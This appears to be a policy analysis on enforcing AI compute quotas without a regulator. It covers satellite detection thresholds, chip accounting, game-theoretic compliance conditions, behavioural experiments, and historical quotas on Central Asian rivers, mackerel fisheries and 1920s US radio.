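The satellite detection limit of roughly 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW), comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. He built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it identified every site in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten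 say, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

Smaller sites blend in mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre needs a large cooling plant, which stands out beside a fairly small building. A 1 MW site can use the same type of equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

There are also far more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records could narrow the search, but millions of mid-size commercial customers have similar demand. A dissolved regulator could also no longer require utilities to hand over those records.

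The table compares the satellite figure with hardware limits from existing rules and proposals, assuming each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power.

| Limit | H100s | Power at one site | Can satellites check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitoring | 16 | 0.016 MW | no |
| Miotti and colleagues: licence | 100 | 0.1 MW | no |
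| US remote-access rule: licence | 750 | 0.75 MW | no |
| Aguirre: licence | 1,000 | 1 MW | no |
| Miotti and colleagues: ban | 10,000 | 10 MW | borderline |
| Aguirre: ban | 100,000 | 100 MW | yes, unless someone hides the site |

Satellites can help enforce only the two bans. Every licensing or monitoring threshold is at least ten times too low for satellites to detect, so enforcing those thresholds depends on declarations, sales records or inspectors. As chips become more efficient, the same amount of compute will draw less power, so satellites will miss larger amounts of it.

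The same comparison works for caps on training runs. A site with 10,000 H100s at half their top speed does 5 × 10^18 operations per second. It would reach the strictest proposed cap in:

10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^18) = 200,000 seconds

This is a little over two days. The same site would need more than six years to reach the loosest cap, 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders with satellite images could therefore police the loosest cap reasonably well for now, but not the strictest, because a company that wanted to break the loosest cap within a year would need a much larger and more visible data centre.

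### Counting chips from the inside

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because of the limits of satellite images. They also point out that data centres can increasingly work together on one training run, so counting large buildings would not show how much compute a laboratory can use.

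The simplest version needs no new technology. Each holder declares its chips, and inspectors visit to count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. Countries could begin immediately, but only if they let the inspectors in. Chips that report their own location would make some visits unnecessary, but they would need better security than today's chips have.

Counting the chips does not show what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, called "compute accounting". A data centre logs its work, and inspectors check the log, for example by rerunning part of a declared job. The data centre then has to show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden run.

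How hard it is to rule out a forbidden run depends heavily on the cap. At half speed, an H100 does about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.3% of those hours to rule out one forbidden run. If it were 10^27 FLOP, a forbidden run would need 556 million chip-hours, more than the site could supply in six years, so inspectors would not need the site's log unless it was working with other sites.

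Closing the regulator would probably end this kind of accounting at once. Inspectors would lose their right of entry, and rivals would have little reason to trust a company's own log if no one checked it. Chipmakers would still have their sales records, and researchers could keep compiling them, but only while the companies chose to share them.

The regulator could make these gaps less harmful by doing a full count before it closed and giving a copy to every government in the agreement. They would then have a common starting point, as the United States had with Russia's declaration of September 2022. The agreement would also have to require chipmakers to report new sales directly to all member governments, so that they could keep the count current after the regulator closed.

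## Why holders keep to a quota that nobody enforces

A company that could exceed its quota without paying a fine may still keep to it, because it expects its rivals to abandon their own quotas if they find out it has exceeded its own. Russia made a similar bargain in February 2026, when it promised to stay within the old New START limits for as long as the United States did. Game theorists study such bargains as repeated games, in which the same players repeatedly face the same choice and can respond to what the others did earlier.

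### When compliance pays without a fine

Suppose that all holders keep to their quotas until they notice a breach, and then abandon them for good. Whether a holder gains by breaching depends on five quantities:

- *g* is what it gains per period by exceeding its quota while the others comply.
- *l* is what it loses per period, compared with general compliance, once the others have stopped complying.
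- *d* is the weight it puts on the next period. At 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.
- *t* is the number of periods before the others notice.
- *F* is the fine it pays when they do.

A holder that breaches gains *g* for *t* periods and loses *l* in every period after that. In today's terms, these add up to:

gains: g(1 + d + … + d^(t−1)) = g(1 − d^t)/(1 − d)

losses: l(d^t + d^(t+1) + …) = l × d^t/(1 − d)

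Without a fine, the holder has no reason to breach if the gains are no larger than the losses, so g(1 − d^t) ≤ l × d^t. Rearranging gives the condition for compliance:

d^t ≥ g/(g + l)

For a holder with *g* = 4, *l* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 4/5, or 0.8. If the others notice a breach after one period, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the holder keeps to the quota. If they take four periods, it is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, and the holder does not.

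A fine F can make up the difference, but the holder pays it only after *t* periods, so its discounted value, d^t × F, must cover the net gain from the breach.

| Periods before others notice | d^t | Net gain from a breach without a fine | Smallest fine that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −5.0 | none needed |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.5 | none needed |
| 3 | 0.73 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 7.2 | 11.0 |

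Losing the regulator's measurements can therefore matter more than losing its fines. Holders who notice breaches within a period or two keep to the quota without a fine. If the closure means they take four periods to notice, keeping them to the quota requires a fine of about 11, nearly three times what a breach earns per period, and the office that would have collected it no longer exists.

The closure could also lower *d*, the weight a holder puts on the next period, because *d* includes the chance that the quotas will still exist then. If a holder thinks the quotas have a 10% chance of collapsing each period whatever it does, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The quota then barely holds if the other holders notice a breach after one period, and fails if they take two.

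Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how much the speed of response affects cooperation. They paired people anonymously for 60 seconds in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. When players could switch at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When they could act only eight times in the minute, they cooperated less than half as much, and players with a single choice hardly cooperated at all. When Friedman and Oprea also varied the number of moves, cooperation rose almost linearly as the time between moves shrank.

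### Where the bargain breaks down

The calculation is most convincing when there are only two holders. If there are twenty, a small breach by one does little harm to the other nineteen, who would probably hurt themselves more by abandoning every limit in response. They may well ignore the breach, and a holder considering one can guess that they will.

False alarms also become more common with more holders. If each holder has a 1% chance per period of seeming to breach its quota by mistake, two holders will have a false alarm in about 2% of periods and twenty holders in about 18%. If an agreement among twenty holders ended at the first apparent breach, a false alarm would more likely than not end it within four periods.

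Holders can reduce this problem by retaliating for a limited time. In the example, six periods of retaliation are enough to deter a one-period breach that the others notice immediately afterwards. But if the others take four periods to notice, even permanent retaliation is not enough to deter a breach.

The condition also has to hold for each holder separately. A laboratory with *g* = 10 and *l* = 1 needs d^t to be at least 0.91, so at *d* = 0.9 it will breach its quota even if its rivals notice after one period. The leading laboratory may expect to win an open race, in which case it loses nothing when the others stop complying, and *l* is zero or negative. No amount of patience or inspection would then keep it within its quota, and only a penalty or physical control could.

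Some evidence suggests that people with more to gain hold back anyway. Willis, Stranlund and Cardenas (2002), in *Economic inequality and burden-sharing in the provision of local environmental quality*, studied a game in which players shared a resource and some had better alternatives to using it than others. Players with poor alternatives had more reason to use the resource, but they showed more restraint relative to the purely self-interested choice. Expecting the same of a company that answers to shareholders would be risky.

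A dispute over shares can end the bargain even when every holder wants to keep it. If a laboratory believes its quota is larger than its rivals think it is, it may buy chips in good faith and its rivals may see a breach. They then buy more chips themselves, and the laboratory sees their purchases as the first breach. Retaliation deters cheating only if the holders agree on what counts as cheating, which is another reason to preserve the register.

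The most serious problem for AI is that one breach might win a lasting lead. The calculation assumes that the cheater will still care about retaliation later, but a laboratory that was far enough ahead might not. In the example, complying is worth 5 more than breaching when the others notice after one period. If a successful breach also brought a lead worth 100, a 6% chance of success would make a breach attractive. The other laboratories can do the same calculation, which gives them a reason to breach first.

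Fast detection helps in this case only if someone can stop the training run before it finishes. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Nobody knows whether a single run could produce a lasting lead, but a holder that believes it might has a reason to exceed its quota.

### The old quota as a focal point

Holders who would comply with a limit of 10,000 chips each would probably also comply with 9,000 or 11,000. But they have to settle on one number, and without a regulator they may have no way to negotiate it. The old quota can then serve as what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a solution that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. If the last official figure was 10,000, nobody has to propose it, whereas a government that proposes 12,000 has to explain why, and its rivals will suspect that the number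 favours it.

A familiar quota removes some of the holders' uncertainty about what the others will do, even when nobody enforces it. This matters because people in repeated games often fail to cooperate when they are unsure how others will act. Martinez Martinez and Normann describe this strategic uncertainty as a key factor in experiments.

A quota has to be public to be a focal point. A treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP would work well, as would a published schedule for lowering it, because everyone could look up the same figure for each year. The US limit on H200 sales to China would be a poor focal point because it depends on the exporter's own sales records.

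A focal point also can't make compliance worthwhile for a holder who would gain from a breach. It only defines compliance, and it stops doing so once several holders have openly exceeded the quota.

### Rules with little enforcement

Economists have tested these ideas in common-pool games. Each player chooses how much to take from a shared resource and earns more by taking more, but everyone earns less as the total rises. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1991) tested whether players could make credible promises without an outside enforcer, using communication alone, sanctions alone and the two together. According to *Why feed the Leviathan?* (Guillen, Schwieren and Staffiero, 2006), the results showed that communication and sanctions can both reduce overuse.

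In an experiment in three rural areas of Colombia, a weakly enforced outside rule worked less well than letting people talk to each other. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) describes the experiment, which involved 112 villagers in 14 groups of eight. In each round, every player chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood, which damaged the local water supply. The group did best if everyone chose one month, but purely selfish players would end up at six. In the first 8 to 11 rounds, when players could not talk, they averaged about 4.4 months.

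Five groups then received a quota of one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being audited each round and, if caught, lost 100 points for every extra month. The average fell below two months in the first round under the quota. But the players learned that the penalty was weak and that others were ignoring the quota, and in the last three rounds they averaged 4.13 months, the same as in the last three rounds before it was introduced. The other nine groups had no quota but could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average fell from 4.39 to 3.53 months and stayed there.

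Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule crowded out people's concern for the group. Their main evidence is that the time players chose to spend gathering firewood moved closer to the most selfish choice, from 3.5 months below it to 1.7 months below. Part of this change occurred because the fine lowered the most selfish choice. If the rest of the group spent 29 months in total, for example, a selfish player's best choice was eight months without the fine and seven with it. People took as much firewood as before, but the same behaviour now counted as more selfish.

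The experiment is better evidence that a weak rule loses its effect than that it makes people behave worse. One of the five groups with the quota, however, stayed highly cooperative throughout, and by the end it earned more than twice as much per round as the other four.

A second Colombian experiment tested whether people keep to a limit that they know but have refused to enforce. Rodríguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cardenas (2007), in *Institutions influence preferences*, studied 64 groups of five villagers over 20 rounds. Each round, players took between one and eight tokens, and the group did best if everyone took one. After round 10, the experimenter explained to most groups that a fine for taking more than one would be in their interest. Some groups had the fine imposed on them and others voted on it. Under the fine, one player in five faced inspection each round. The fine was either 175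 or 50 per extra token, and nobody could earn more than 880 a round.

| Rule | What selfish players would take | Average taken |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 8 | 4.6 |
| High fine | 1 | 2.3 |
| Low fine | 6 | 2.7 |
| Fine proposed but rejected | 8 | 3.7 |

The low fine worked almost as well as the high one, although it was too small to deter a selfish player. The 16 groups that voted against a fine also took much less at first, even though the only change was that someone had told them the right number. Their restraint then wore off. In some of these groups, players cooperated for several rounds and then stopped abruptly.

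Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues describe the low level of use as a focal point the experimenter had created. They estimate that about two-thirds of players in groups that rejected the fine were conditional cooperators, who held back only while others did, compared with about a fifth in groups with a fine. These estimates come from a model fitted to players' choices, and groups that reject a fine may already differ from other groups. Still, the pattern suggests that an old compute quota could hold for a while after its regulator closed, then collapse quickly after one visible breach.

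It also suggests that a small penalty is worth keeping if some government can still impose it. The weak fine in the firewood game did not help for long, perhaps because its players were about a third as likely to face an inspection.

### Removing the enforcer midway

The groups that rejected the fine had never been subject to one, so they resemble holders with an old quota more than holders who have lost a regulator. Two other experiments did remove an enforcer, with opposite results.

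Guillen and colleagues put 120 students in Barcelona into groups of five. In each round, every player had 10 units and decided how many to put into a fund. If the fund reached 31 units, each player received 12, and if it fell short, the contributions were lost. For seven rounds, in 18 of the groups, anyone who contributed less than 6 units was fined 6, and each player paid 3 a round for the system. The experimenters then removed the fine from nine of these groups. The other nine voted on whether to keep it, and all nine chose to drop it.

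Over the next seven rounds, these 18 groups still reached the target 56% of the time. The six groups that had never had a fine reached it 7% of the time in their first seven rounds and never in the last seven. But the effect was fading, and only 8 of the 18 groups reached the target in the final round.

Groups that had always reached the target while the fine was in place reached it about 75% of the time after it was removed, compared with about 21% for groups that had missed it once. Holders would therefore be more likely to keep to their compute quotas if the regulator closed after years of reliable compliance than if it closed after a scandal.

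Romaniuc, Farrow and colleagues (2016), in *The perils of government enforcement*, found that removing a fine left contributions to a shared account lower than if the fine had never existed. Their players, in groups of four in Montpellier, chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute and could send each other points to express disapproval. Some groups also had a small automatic fine for ten rounds, and then lost it. In the next ten rounds, they contributed an average of 3.8 tokens, compared with 9.3 in groups that had only ever had disapproval. The groups that had lost the fine sent more disapproval, but their lowest contributors no longer responded to it.

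The difference probably comes from what a cheater could gain. In the Barcelona game, a player whose partners contributed 25 units earned 16 by contributing 6 and only 10 by contributing nothing. Once a group had learned to reach the target, nobody could gain by cheating, so *g* was negative. In Montpellier, a player gained 0.6 from every token held back, whatever the others did. A compute quota that limits anyone who wants more chips is closer to the Montpellier game, so the Barcelona result gives little reason to expect the quota to survive.

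Withdrawing an incentive doesn't always leave people less cooperative than they were before it was introduced. In a similar experiment, Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) gave farmers in rural Colombia temporary payments for conservation. After the payments ended, contributions fell no lower than their level before the payments began. But a farmer who loses a payment may feel differently from a company that has escaped a fine.

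### From villagers to AI companies

The stakes in these games were small. The students in Barcelona earned about €6 each, and the Colombian villagers one or two days' wages. Larger stakes would change how much guilt and goodwill matter, but not the compliance condition, because multiplying both *g* and *l* by a million leaves g/(g + l) the same. The villagers took 4.6 tokens when selfish players would have taken eight, and it's hard to believe a company would show the same restraint with billions of dollars at stake.

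The players were also individuals making their own choices, whereas a government or company decides through officials and boards, who may be replaced by people with different views of the quota. Either can also hide chips, rent them through another company or leave the agreement, none of which the players could do. Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet note that most studies of this kind used university students. The firewood players were more realistic in that they depended on local forests, but most had known each other for years.

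Players in these games also could not win a lasting lead. A player who lost out in one round had the same choices in the next, so they could always retaliate. The experiments therefore cannot show whether laboratories would keep to a quota if one of them believed that a single large training run would put it permanently ahead.

The experimenters also kept counting the group's total after they removed the fines. In Barcelona, every player saw the exact figure after each round. Closing a compute regulator would probably end the official count along with the fines, so its quotas would be harder to maintain than the rules in these experiments.

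## Quotas in rivers, fisheries and radio

Governments, fishing fleets and broadcasters have gone without an enforcer for much longer than the players in those experiments, who did so for ten rounds or so. Five Central Asian states still divide their two main rivers largely by quotas that Soviet officials set in the 1980s. The countries that fish for Atlantic mackerel stopped agreeing on shares in about 2010, and their quotas now regularly add up to far more than scientists advise. American radio stations began leaving their assigned frequencies within months of the government admitting that it couldn't enforce them.

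### Soviet water shares without the Soviet Union

The Amu Darya and the Syr Darya carry about 90% of Central Asia's river flow. The Soviet water ministry divided the Syr Darya among four republics in February 1984 and the Amu Darya in September 1987. The shares usually cited, rounded to the nearest per cent, are:

| Republic | Amu Darya | Syr Darya |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 48% | 52% |
| Turkmenistan | 36% | none |
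| Kazakhstan | none | 38% |
| Tajikistan | 15% | 9% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1% | 1% |

Most of the water came from the mountains of Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan, but most of it went to cotton fields downstream. This worked while Moscow planned the region as one economy and could compensate the upstream republics in other ways.

The ministry disappeared with the Soviet Union in December 1991. On 18 February 1992 the five new states signed an agreement in Almaty that kept the existing water shares and created a joint commission to set limits for each season. These limits were binding on every water user, and the states had to consider any change to the agreement together. The agreement contained no penalties. The states promised to work some out by the end of 1992, but they don't seem to have created an effective system.

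They also kept two Soviet basin agencies, one for each river, to run the main canal intakes. The agencies can measure the water passing through and partly close the gates when a country has used up its limit. They don't control the large hydroelectric dams upstream, which belong to Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

The Interstate Commission for Water Coordination is still the main formal body for dividing the rivers, according to The Times of Central Asia. In November 2025 it limited withdrawals from the Amu Darya to nearly 55.4 billion cubic metres for the year to October 2026. Kun.uz, an Uzbek news site, reports the main allocations as 22 billion each for Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan and 9.8 billion for Tajikistan. Turkmenistan's amount is the same as in the Soviet plan, which gave it 36% of about 61.5 billion. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan agreed to the equal split in 1996, so part of the Soviet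 division has changed.

A single season's limits can be quite different from the annual shares. For the Syr Darya, 24.kg's *Central Asian countries agree on water limits for 2025-2026* gives a total of 4.21 billion cubic metres, of which 79% goes to Uzbekistan. 24.kg calls this the growing-season limit, but The Times of Central Asia assigns it to the non-growing season, which fits better with a decision made in November.

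In years of normal flow, the states generally seem to take about what the limits allow. Sputnik Ўзбекистон's *Қўштепа канали, Роғун ГЭС ва сув тақчиллиги* (2026) reports that Uzbekistan's water minister, Shavkat Khamraev, said in November 2026 that his country was receiving its Amu Darya limits and that Tajikistan had not reduced Uzbekistan's share. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but a downstream country's minister has reason to complain if his neighbours take too much.

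According to Khamraev, Uzbekistan has also cut its annual water use from all sources, from an average of 64 billion cubic metres before independence to 51 or 52 billion now, although its population has doubled. The ministry claims to have saved nearly 10.7 billion cubic metres in the first ten months of 2026 through measures such as lining canals with concrete.

The limits are harder to uphold in dry years. During the drought of 2000 and 2001, the commission lowered them, but users did not share the shortage evenly. By most accounts, upstream users took most of their allocations, while Karakalpakstan, the Uzbek region at the end of the Amu Darya, received roughly half its allocation or less. Part of the problem was within Uzbekistan, where upstream provinces also took water first.

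A quota can hold without fines if each user complies to avoid retaliation from the others. That bargain is weaker along a river. An upstream user can take too much and leave less for everyone below, but a downstream user can't retaliate by taking more, because the water has already gone. The commission's record in normal years is therefore better evidence that users find the limits convenient than that the limits would hold under pressure.

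### Summer water for winter fuel

The Soviet system also included an exchange of water for fuel, which broke down soon after independence. Kyrgyzstan's Toktogul reservoir, on a tributary of the Syr Darya, stored water in winter and released it in summer, when Uzbek and Kazakh farmers needed it. In return, Kyrgyzstan received coal, gas and oil for winter heating.

After 1991, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan began to charge Kyrgyzstan closer to market prices for fuel. Kyrgyzstan could not easily pay, so it ran more water through the Toktogul reservoir's turbines in winter to make electricity. In Soviet times the reservoir had released about three-quarters of its water in the growing season. By the late 1990s it was releasing more than half in winter, which flooded land downstream and left less water for summer crops.

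The countries tried to restore the exchange in a 1998 agreement, which provided for compensation in fuel or money. They had to settle the quantities every year, and deliveries often came late or fell short. Kyrgyzstan has since proposed renewing cooperation on the terms of that agreement.

The shares lasted longer because they mostly required countries to keep doing what they were already doing. A country that wanted more than its share would have needed expensive new canals, pumps and fields. The exchange required someone to deliver fuel every year at a price both sides accepted, and the price had changed completely. Kyrgyzstan could also break its side immediately, because its own engineers operated the dam, and doing so gave it heating and light. The basin agency could only divide the water that Kyrgyzstan released.

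Uzbekistan and Tajikistan are still negotiating how much water Tajikistan's Norak reservoir should release each month, according to Sputnik Ўзбекистон. Tajikistan is also filling a much larger reservoir at Rogun, which will hold 13.3 billion cubic metres, and expects to finish in about 2035.

This suggests that a plain limit on compute may outlast one that countries accept in exchange for something else. For example, if a country accepted a low chip quota in return for guaranteed access to foreign data centres, the quota would depend on someone continuing to provide that access at an acceptable price.

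### Afghanistan's canal

Afghanistan has never been part of the five-state system, although the Amu Darya forms much of its northern border. Soviet planners assumed Afghanistan would take only about 2.1 billion cubic metres a year from the river, and only former Soviet republics signed the 1992 agreement. Its absence mattered little while it was too poor and too often at war to build large canals.

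The Taliban government began the 285-kilometre Qosh Tepa canal in 2022 to irrigate more than 500,000 hectares. Berliner Zeitung's *Wassermangel in Zentralasien* reports that workers have finished 99% of the excavation, by the Taliban's account, but are still building the intake, 47 bridges and parts of the control system. No comprehensive agreement binds Afghanistan and its neighbours.

The canal may take up to 10 billion cubic metres in wet years and 6 billion in dry ones. Sputnik Ўзбекистон's *ОАВ* (2026) attributes these figures to preliminary Afghan calculations. Berliner Zeitung attributes them to Khamraev, who described them as conceivable if withdrawals depended on the river's level. In March 2026 Khamraev had warned that even 4 billion a year could seriously threaten Uzbek farming.

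Ten billion is 18% of the current limit for the whole five-state system. Suppose the canal took 6 billion in a year when the usual limits applied. If Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, whose main intakes are further downstream, divided the loss equally, each would have 19 billion instead of 22 billion. Both countries would receive less water than they were allotted, even though nobody had broken the 1992 agreement.

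Khamraev expects Afghanistan to take no water through the canal before 2030. Afghan officials have said that water will flow soon but have given no date or amount. Khamraev plans to sign an agreement on volumes once construction is complete. Waiting until then will probably weaken Uzbekistan's position, because Afghanistan will be able to take the water without an agreement.

### Mackerel with an agreed total but no agreed shares

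Mackerel in the North-East Atlantic swim through several countries' waters and international waters. The agreement on sharing the catch ended, but the institutions around it survived. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, still advises on the total catch every year. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) still regulates fishing in international waters, though only 14% of the 2024 catch came from there.

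From 2000 to 2004, the mackerel quotas that governments agreed on closely matched scientific advice. The figures in ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) add up to 3.09 million tonnes of advised catch and 3.08 million tonnes of quotas for those years, but boats caught 14% more than advised.

Then the fish began to appear further north and west. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,263 in 2011, about a sixth of the total catch by all countries. The Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Both wanted shares based on where the fish now were, while the countries with a longer history of fishing them wanted shares based on past catches. No quota agreement has included all the countries involved since 2010.

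The EU, Norway and the Faroes made a smaller sharing deal in 2014, but it excluded Iceland. It lapsed at the end of 2020, after Britain had left the EU and become a separate party. The table compares the advice with the total quotas governments declared, in thousands of tonnes. The quotas include fish carried over from one year to the next.

| Year | Advised catch | Sum of national quotas | Quotas above advice | Actual catch |
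|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 37% | 1,100 |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 37% | 1,161 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 81% | 1,024 |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 12% | 838 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 18% | 1,032 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 41% | 1,083 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 49% | 1,047 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 52% | 1,057 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 34% | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 32% | 755 (estimate) |

The excess grew after the smaller deal lapsed, but it was already large in 2018, when the deal was still in force. That year looks especially bad because scientists cut their recommended catch by 36%, while governments cut their quotas by only 15%.

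The problem is how to divide the total catch. According to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, six delegations, including the EU and the UK, agreed in October 2024 to limit the 2025 catch to 576,958 tonnes, the amount ICES advised. Each government then set its own quota. Together with Russia's, these quotas came to 760,714 tonnes, or 132% of the agreed total. Every government could say that it supported the scientific limit and was taking only its fair share.

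The governments control their own boats reasonably well. From 2021 to 2024, the catch was about 10% below the sum of national quotas each year. Scientific advice also still has some influence, since governments cut their quotas by 36% between 2023 and 2025 as the advised catch fell by 26%. But even with national enforcement and an agreed scientific number, governments could not keep the total within the advice without agreeing on each country's share.

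The spawning stock has fallen below the 3.07 million tonnes that ICES treats as the critical limit. ICES estimated it at 2.74 million tonnes in 2025 and advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70%. This would give the stock an even chance of returning above the limit in 2027.

### The December 2025 deal and the cap on Russia

On 15 December 2025 the Faroes, Iceland, Norway and the UK agreed on shares among themselves. The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives the UK 30.55% of the total catch, Norway 26.40%, the Faroes 12.00% and Iceland 10.50%. The arrangement applies through 2028 and then rolls over unless the parties agree otherwise or one of them gives at least 12 months' notice.

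But the four set the total for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes, 71% above ICES's headline advice. ICES had listed that total among its alternatives and estimated a 57% chance that catching that much would leave the stock below the critical limit in 2027.

The four countries' shares under the deal also add up to 79.45%, or about 237,600 tonnes, which is more than ICES advised for all countries combined. That left about 61,400 tonnes for the EU, Greenland and Russia, less than the 67,548 tonnes that Russia alone set as its quota.

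Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reports the European fishing industry's complaint that the deal rewarded countries for the inflated quotas they had set in earlier years. The industry has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but the incentive it describes is real. Governments that expect to negotiate shares based on recent catches have a reason to catch more beforehand. Sharing talks among the coastal states on 5 and 6 March 2026 then ended without agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*.

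The other NEAFC members did agree on Russia, voting in June 2026 to cap its catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, or 0.5% of the four countries' total. According to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), the measure also bars members' vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceed the cap or taking fish from them at sea. Russia objected, but the measure came into force on 28 August.

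The EU, the UK and Iceland apply the same restrictions in their own waters and ports. The EU had already refused port access that summer to vessels carrying Russian mackerel caught above the cap, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). These countries can't easily stop a Russian trawler in the open ocean, but they can make it expensive to stay there and sell its catch. This quota had the strongest enforcement, and it was imposed on a country that the others already wanted to punish.

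ICES has advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, an increase of 102%. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) attributes the increase to the spawning stock's recovery above the precautionary limit. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* instead refers to the critical threshold, which is about a quarter lower.

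Some fishermen will still have to catch less. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut, presumably from the catch expected in 2026. If so, that expected catch would be close to 400,000 tonnes, more than twice what scientists advised for that year.

In October 2026 the six coastal parties accepted the new total but again failed to agree on shares, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. NEAFC adopted the total by majority vote the following month, with 1,765 tonnes for Russia. Russia voted against the decision, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027 under new* reports that the Faroes have given Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel in a separate fishing deal for 2027. That is nearly three times the NEAFC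 figure, although the Faroes may be able to supply it from their own share.

The scientific work continues throughout, and the four countries have asked ICES to model what would happen if catches were consistently 10, 20 or 30% above its advice. Buyers have also put some pressure on the governments. The fisheries for mackerel and two other shared stocks have lost their certification from the Marine Stewardship Council, which labels sustainable seafood, because the countries have not reached agreements. The council estimates that boats have caught about 7.5 million tonnes more from the three stocks in ten years than scientists advised, according to Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*. Losing the label has not yet led to a full sharing deal.

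### American radio, 1926 to 1927

The American radio quotas failed much faster. Under the Radio Act of 1912, a station needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, and by the 1920s the department was also assigning stations their frequencies and hours. Two stations on the same frequency in the same area would interfere with each other, so each assignment was in effect a quota of one channel.

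The department managed this fairly well for several years, although its legal powers were doubtful. When it objected that the Los Angeles evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson was broadcasting off her frequency, she replied, "You cannot expect the almighty to abide by your wave length nonsense." She then returned to her frequency, according to a Clemson University economics blog.

Zenith, a radio manufacturer, had a station in Chicago that was licensed to broadcast for only two hours a week, so the company moved it to a frequency that the United States had left to Canada. The Commerce Department took Zenith to court, but in April 1926 a federal district court ruled that the department had no power to stop the station from using the frequency.

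Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, could have appealed but instead asked the Attorney General's office for its opinion. In July the office agreed that the 1912 act gave him no authority to assign frequencies, transmitting power or hours. Hoover then announced that he would stop trying to assign them, which a Hoover Institution review treats as a deliberate abandonment of his powers. The Commerce Department stayed open and kept issuing licences, much as the Bureau of Industry and Security stayed open after renouncing its chip allocations in 2025.

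By the Supreme Court's later count, almost 200 new stations began broadcasting between July 1926 and February 1927. There had been somewhat over 500, so the number rose by more than a third. Existing stations also changed frequency, raised their power and broadcast for longer, often without regard to the interference this caused.

One of the stations that suffered interference, the Chicago Tribune's WGN, went to state court after another local broadcaster, Oak Leaves, moved too close to the frequency on which WGN had built its audience. In November 1926 a Cook County judge ruled that WGN had acquired a right by using the frequency first and investing in it. He ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilohertz away.

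Congress acted quickly to stop such rights from spreading. In December it limited new licences to 90 days and required applicants to give up any claim to own a frequency. The Radio Act of February 1927 then ended all existing licences after a short transition and created a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence if the station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1928 the commission gave most of the country's stations new assignments.

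### Chaos or emerging property rights

The standard account is that radio needed a regulator because too many people wanted too few frequencies. The Supreme Court adopted this view in 1943, when it upheld the government's power to regulate radio networks. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, the Court said the spectrum was "simply not large enough to accommodate everybody". On this account, the winter of 1926 showed what happens when nobody assigns frequencies.

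The economist Thomas Hazlett disagrees, arguing in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that private rights to frequencies were already developing. According to a Hoover Institution summary of his case, the Commerce Department had enforced a first-come, first-served rule, and stations registered their frequencies with the department and bought and sold them. The Oak Leaves ruling would have protected the same rights through the courts.

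Hazlett argues that frequencies were scarce because they were given away, and that the Supreme Court mistook this shortage for a physical limit. He thinks the breakdown was "strategic" because Hoover wanted more power over who could broadcast and the large stations wanted a licensing system that would keep out competitors. A few months of interference helped persuade Congress to give both what they wanted.

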